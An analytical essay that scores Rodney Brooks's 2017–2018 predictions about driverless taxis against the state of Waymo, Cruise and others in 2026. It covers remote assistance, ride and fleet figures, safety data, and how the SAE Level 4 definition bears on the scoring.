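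Waymo uses an app called Honk to find tow trucks for cars with serious faults. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the same app offers gig workers around $20 to go and fix minor problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. The open door is a kind of problem missing from his 2017 list. Closing it requires an arm, which the car lacks, rather than intelligence. A taxi driver would close the door at no charge, but a taxi's fares have to support a driver on every trip, while Waymo pays the gig worker only when something goes wrong.

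Charging turned out to be the easiest question on Brooks's list. He had asked whether cars would return to base for a human to refuel them, or whether cities would need automatic stations. Waymo's cars return to base, where people clean them and plug them in, so the company needed a depot and staff but no new public infrastructure. This suits a fleet, but it would be less useful to someone who owned a driverless car and wanted it to charge itself downtown, which is closer to what people expected when Brooks wrote.

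### Passengers

Brooks often told inexperienced taxi drivers to take a different route, and he wanted to be able to correct an autonomous car in the same way. He expected to talk to it and give it detailed instructions when it was "clearly screwing up", if the law allowed an unlicensed passenger to do so.

The companies mostly avoided that legal problem by taking advice from paid staff. A Waymo rider chooses the destination, but the company makes the final decision about exactly where the car stops, whereas a human driver would listen to the passenger. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and complained that the car chose where to pick him up, rarely dropped him at his own door, and didn't warn him when it was going to stop somewhere else.

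The question about licenses remains, but it now concerns the remote agents. Markey's office argues that anyone who influences how a car drives on American roads should hold an American license. California's new regulations set licensing qualifications for remote assistants as well as for people who drive cars remotely.

Brooks also mentioned the possibility of a carload of teenagers pranking the car, but set it aside. One of his readers predicted that the cars would record such passengers on video and contact the company. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes roughly that happening. Two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from a Waymo car when the company disabled it and alerted the police. Waymo can therefore overrule its passengers when necessary, but it has to monitor them to do so.

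Passengers who fall asleep and give no instructions have caused more trouble. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles and woke nearly an hour after it had ended, when firefighters opened the door. A remote agent had tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, found that this happens so often in Austin that emergency crews call the incidents "sleepers". The city recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months of service, or about one every three days. Brooks has cited an estimate of 100 Waymos in Austin in August 2025, which would mean roughly one call per car.

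A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but a robotaxi's remote agent has only a camera and a loudspeaker. The agent can't easily tell a heavy sleeper from someone who has had a stroke, so company protocols often require a 911 call, and the crew that responds has to assume a medical emergency. Brooks missed this problem because he defined a "Careless" as a car with "a conscious person in it".

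Of the questions Brooks raises here, charging is settled, and pulling a car over seems nearly settled. California has decided who receives the citation but has not attached a fine. Responding to officers' gestures, emergency scenes and school buses still depends partly on the car's software, and problems with the last two have led to a federal warning and a recall. People do the remaining work. Remote agents talk to the police, gig workers shut the doors, depot staff plug in the charging cables, and in Austin the ambulance service wakes sleeping passengers.

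## How far driverless service has spread, and how the dated forecasts scored

Waymo has grown quickly despite these problems. It served five American cities at the end of 2025. In September 2026 it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and hail a car (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, within a single week, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas it already served (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 cities at the end of October and another 15 that Waymo listed as next.

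The service is less evenly spread than the number of cities suggests. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of the fleet, credited to Bloomberg, that adds up to at least 3,800 cars in September. More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, while San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

The best figures on rides come from California, where companies report them to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50 percent more than in September 2025. In the third quarter, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state, about as many as it gave in all its cities in 2024. But growth has slowed, and the quarter's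 total was 3 percent below the previous quarter's because July and August were weak.

Waymo's last national figure, from February, was more than 400,000 rides a week. Herger's estimate of four million a month is probably too high, because he started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area, which is close to the state's figure for all of California. If Waymo's other cars are as busy as the 2,100 or so in California, the whole fleet gives about 2.8 million rides a month, or 650,000 a week. Even that may be too high, since cars in the newest cities may be less busy.

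Driverless service is still a tiny part of American driving. Waymo's cars cover about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Brooks (2025) quoted a Washington Post figure of almost nine billion miles a day for all American driving, or roughly 820 billion a quarter. Waymo's share is about one mile in 16,000. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put the company's total to date at more than 300 million miles, which Americans drive in about 50 minutes.

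Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Brooks worried in 2017 about such empty cars, the "Carempty" case. Some of these miles were driven on the way to a customer, but the miles driven with no ride assigned also rose by half in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may have been preparing to serve new areas.

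Waymo also appears to be losing a lot of money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, Hong reported. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unclear.

The evidence on safety is better. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's third-quarter reports to California give a higher rate, 6.0 collisions per million miles, but the state counts any contact, however minor, so that rate can't be compared with the one for humans. The promise of safer driving seems to be holding up for Waymo, although Brooks wrote in January 2025 that it was "not holding up with real data". These figures count only crashes, however, and leave out obstruction, such as a car blocking a fire engine for ten minutes.

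No other American company comes close to Waymo's scale. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-year post, Brooks (2026) wrote that Amazon's Zoox covered a much smaller part of San Francisco than Waymo and was still "not really available to the public". Zoox also has a small service in Las Vegas. Brooks dismissed Tesla because all its robotaxis had a human driver on board or in a chase car right behind. China has services on Waymo's scale (Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025), but Brooks's forecasts were only about American cities.

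### The table of January 2018

On New Year's Day 2018, Brooks published a table of dated forecasts, most of them labeled NET, for "no earlier than". Five of the forecasts are about the spread of robotaxis.

| Forecast | No earlier than | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with marked pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day | 2022 (2021 in later scorecards) | Cruise opened a night service in San Francisco in 2022 | Right |
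| Services over wider areas in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo was in three cities when 2025 began and passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 | Probably right |
| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Disputed |
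| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport and in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Neither place was on the list of Waymo's service areas in September 2026 | Open |

A NET forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the forecast date. If every robotaxi company had gone bankrupt in 2019, all five of these forecasts would have been correct. They are therefore a fair answer to the companies, which were saying that driverless cars would arrive by 2020 or 2021, but a poor test of whether Brooks knew when the cars would arrive. Brooks (2023) partly allowed for this by explaining that he might recolor a NET forecast as too optimistic if years passed and the event still hadn't happened. He had already done so for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars, which he had forecast for no earlier than 2021.

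The restricted service came closest to what Brooks had described. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran about 32 cars in San Francisco from around 10:30 pm to 5 am in good weather, and kept them out of the most crowded parts of the city. Brooks took three rides in one evening in May 2022. Cruise wouldn't send a car to his house, and the car went ten blocks out of its way, probably to avoid traffic. He found the service about half as fast as a ride with a human driver, but congratulated Cruise on getting so far.

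His original post gives 2022 as the earliest year for such a service, but his later scorecards give 2021. He has said that he never changed the dates, so either the post or the scorecards must contain an error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because no such service ran in a major city before 2022. Waymo's earlier service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, would count against him only if Chandler is considered a major city.

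Brooks scored the fifty-city forecast in July 2026, eighteen months before its deadline. He assumed that Waymo would keep its promise to go from five cities to ten that year, but he didn't think it would then go from ten to fifty in 2027. Waymo reached 14 within about two months. It would now have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027, which is still unlikely, since opening every city on its "up next" list would bring it only to 30.

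The early call is less safe than it looks, however, because Brooks's forecast was about the 100 biggest cities, and several of those are suburbs of other big ones. Mesa and Chandler, outside Phoenix, are on the list, as are Oakland and Fremont, near San Francisco. Counting cities rather than metropolitan areas would put Waymo closer to fifty, perhaps much closer if it expands as planned.

The table also shows how Brooks expected robotaxis to spread, which he predicted less well. He thought cities would adapt to the cars with special lanes, marked passenger pickup stops, and districts closed to human drivers. He expected a major city to create such a district between 2027 and 2031, but in July 2026 he wrote that no city had given the idea any thought, except perhaps Singapore, and that his expectation was "in grave danger". Waymo has reached 15 cities without any of these changes, by making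 its cars cope with ordinary streets. Templeton had said in 2017 that developers would have to do this.

### Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village

In the two neighborhoods in the last row, the law has been an obstacle before the difficulty of the streets could matter. As of early 2026, neither Massachusetts nor New York allowed a commercial robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. New York City gave Waymo its first testing permit in August 2025, but required a trained specialist in the driver's seat.

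Even if both states changed their laws tomorrow, Brooks could easily be right about 2035, because he specified all streets and robotaxi companies choose which streets they serve. In 2022 he never saw Cruise, Waymo or Zoox cars collecting data on his own steep block in San Francisco, though he saw all of them a block away. By 2025 Waymos would drive down the block, and one got into the standoff with the FedEx truck there, but unlike a taxi, Waymo still rarely dropped him at his door.

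### How Cruise changed the scoring

When Brooks reviewed his 2022 rides, he called the Cruise service "truly driverless", believing that nobody was monitoring the car. A year later he had changed his mind about the whole industry.

By then Brooks had taken almost forty Cruise rides. On the last, in October 2023, the car froze in an intersection with another vehicle coming straight at it. He was convinced there would be a violent collision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), but the other driver slowed down. Earlier that month, a driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown the person into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian, then dragged the person about twenty feet as it tried to pull off the road. Cruise did not reveal the dragging at first. California suspended Cruise's driverless operations before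 the end of the month.

Brooks changed his scoring because the New York Times later reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that this was how often the cars requested help, and that the cars resolved many requests before a human looked at them. He said staff were assisting a car 2 to 4 percent of the time on average. He also thought the figure of 1.5 workers included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

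Brooks (2024) took this as proof that Cruise "was not doing autonomous driving after all". He wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" in the table beside the restricted service, and said people had to assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He said he was embarrassed that Cruise had fooled him. General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024, after spending $10 billion on it over nearly a decade.

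Vogt's numbers are less damning than Brooks suggested. If a car needs a human 4 percent of the time, one person could in principle assist 25 cars. Cruise deserved criticism for hiding what its car did to the pedestrian, but that is separate from whether its cars drove themselves.

The change mattered most for the forecast that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service closely resembled the one he had forecast and had arrived eight years before his date. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking the forecast wrong. It covers achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but fall short of what the companies had promised. He put Waymo in this category because humans help its cars, and added that its choice of stopping places was still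 more limited than a human driver's.

Brooks's complaint about stopping places is true but fairly weak. In 2018 he contrasted arbitrary stops with marked points like bus stops, and a car that lets him out half a block from home is much closer to making arbitrary stops. The forecast therefore holds up only if remote help disqualifies Waymo.

### Does a car that asks for help count?

Brooks argued in January 2026 that remote help is "not what level 4 promises", but J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels, allows it. Since 2021 the standard has included a definition of remote assistance, in which the automated system still does all of the driving while it receives advice. In one of the SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unexpected roadwork and a remote human gives it a path around. This is close to Brooks's problem at the T-junction in Cambridgeport.

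Level 4 does require the car to bring itself to a safe state if nobody answers a request for help. That requirement does little for anyone stuck behind the car. A Waymo that stops in its lane during a blackout may fully meet Level 4 and still hold up a bus.

The SAE added its definition three years after Brooks made his forecasts, but his own statements from that period don't suggest that he meant something stricter by "driverless" in 2018. In June 2017 he guessed that remote operators would be "part of the solution". In January 2019 he wrote that a truly driverless service would have "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". A car that takes advice from remote humans meets that standard, because nobody is operating it. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the humans gave advice and did not directly control the steering, brakes and accelerator.

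Brooks had already applied the stricter standard years earlier, when he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, so he did not invent it to save the 2032 forecast. But he has applied it unevenly since. In July 2026 he announced that services with remote help would count toward the fifty-city forecast, saying this made it "easier to pass". That forecast was safe under either definition. He made no such allowance for the 2032 forecast, where it would have counted against him.

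One reader of the January 2025 scorecard complained that Brooks had set such a vague standard that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. The complaint has some merit, and it would be easier to judge if we knew how often the cars need help. The disengagement rates that companies report to California don't measure this. A disengagement happens when a car being tested leaves autonomous mode, usually because the test driver takes over. The automated system stays on during remote assistance, so a car could receive help every mile and never record a disengagement. The reports also cover only testing, not the cars that carry paying passengers.

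In California's ride data, Waymo recorded 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). Brooks reported one intervention every one to two miles in January 2025 and "every few miles" a year later. His figures and Waymo's probably don't measure the same thing, since a car may request help without stopping, or resolve the problem before an agent responds. Still, stops for help are far rarer than one would expect from his figures. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so there is no sign yet that it is falling.

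Brooks has a better reason to care about remote help than the definition of Level 4. Removing the driver was meant to save the driver's wages, and remote staff reduce that saving. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether Waymo makes a profit. This is sensible, but it means that what matters is how much remote help the cars need, rather than whether they need any. In February 2026 Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, so it had replaced most of the labor of driving. Brooks has not said how rare help would have to be before he called a car driverless.

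Brooks has compared driverless taxis with the warehouse robots made by his company Robust AI, which have no remote operators and, he wrote in July 2026, "just work". He also mentioned that anyone in the building can grab a robot by its handlebar and redirect it, so these robots can also get human help, from people nearby. A taxi company can't rely on people in the street to help, so its driverless cars have to call someone.

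By any ordinary meaning of "driverless", the 2032 forecast was about eight years too pessimistic. Brooks has one defense, which he set out in advance but has hardly used for this forecast. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Waymo has not shown that it is profitable. If it never makes a profit and shuts down as Cruise did, Brooks could reasonably say that San Francisco had only a long, expensive demonstration.

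In January 2025, Brooks gave Waymo two years to win enough business, and get close enough to a profit, to justify raising the money to expand to every large American city. If it failed, he thought the idea of driverless service would be dead for at least a decade or two. Waymo has since raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion, but Alphabet's accounts don't yet show that it is close to a profit. The two years end in January 2027.
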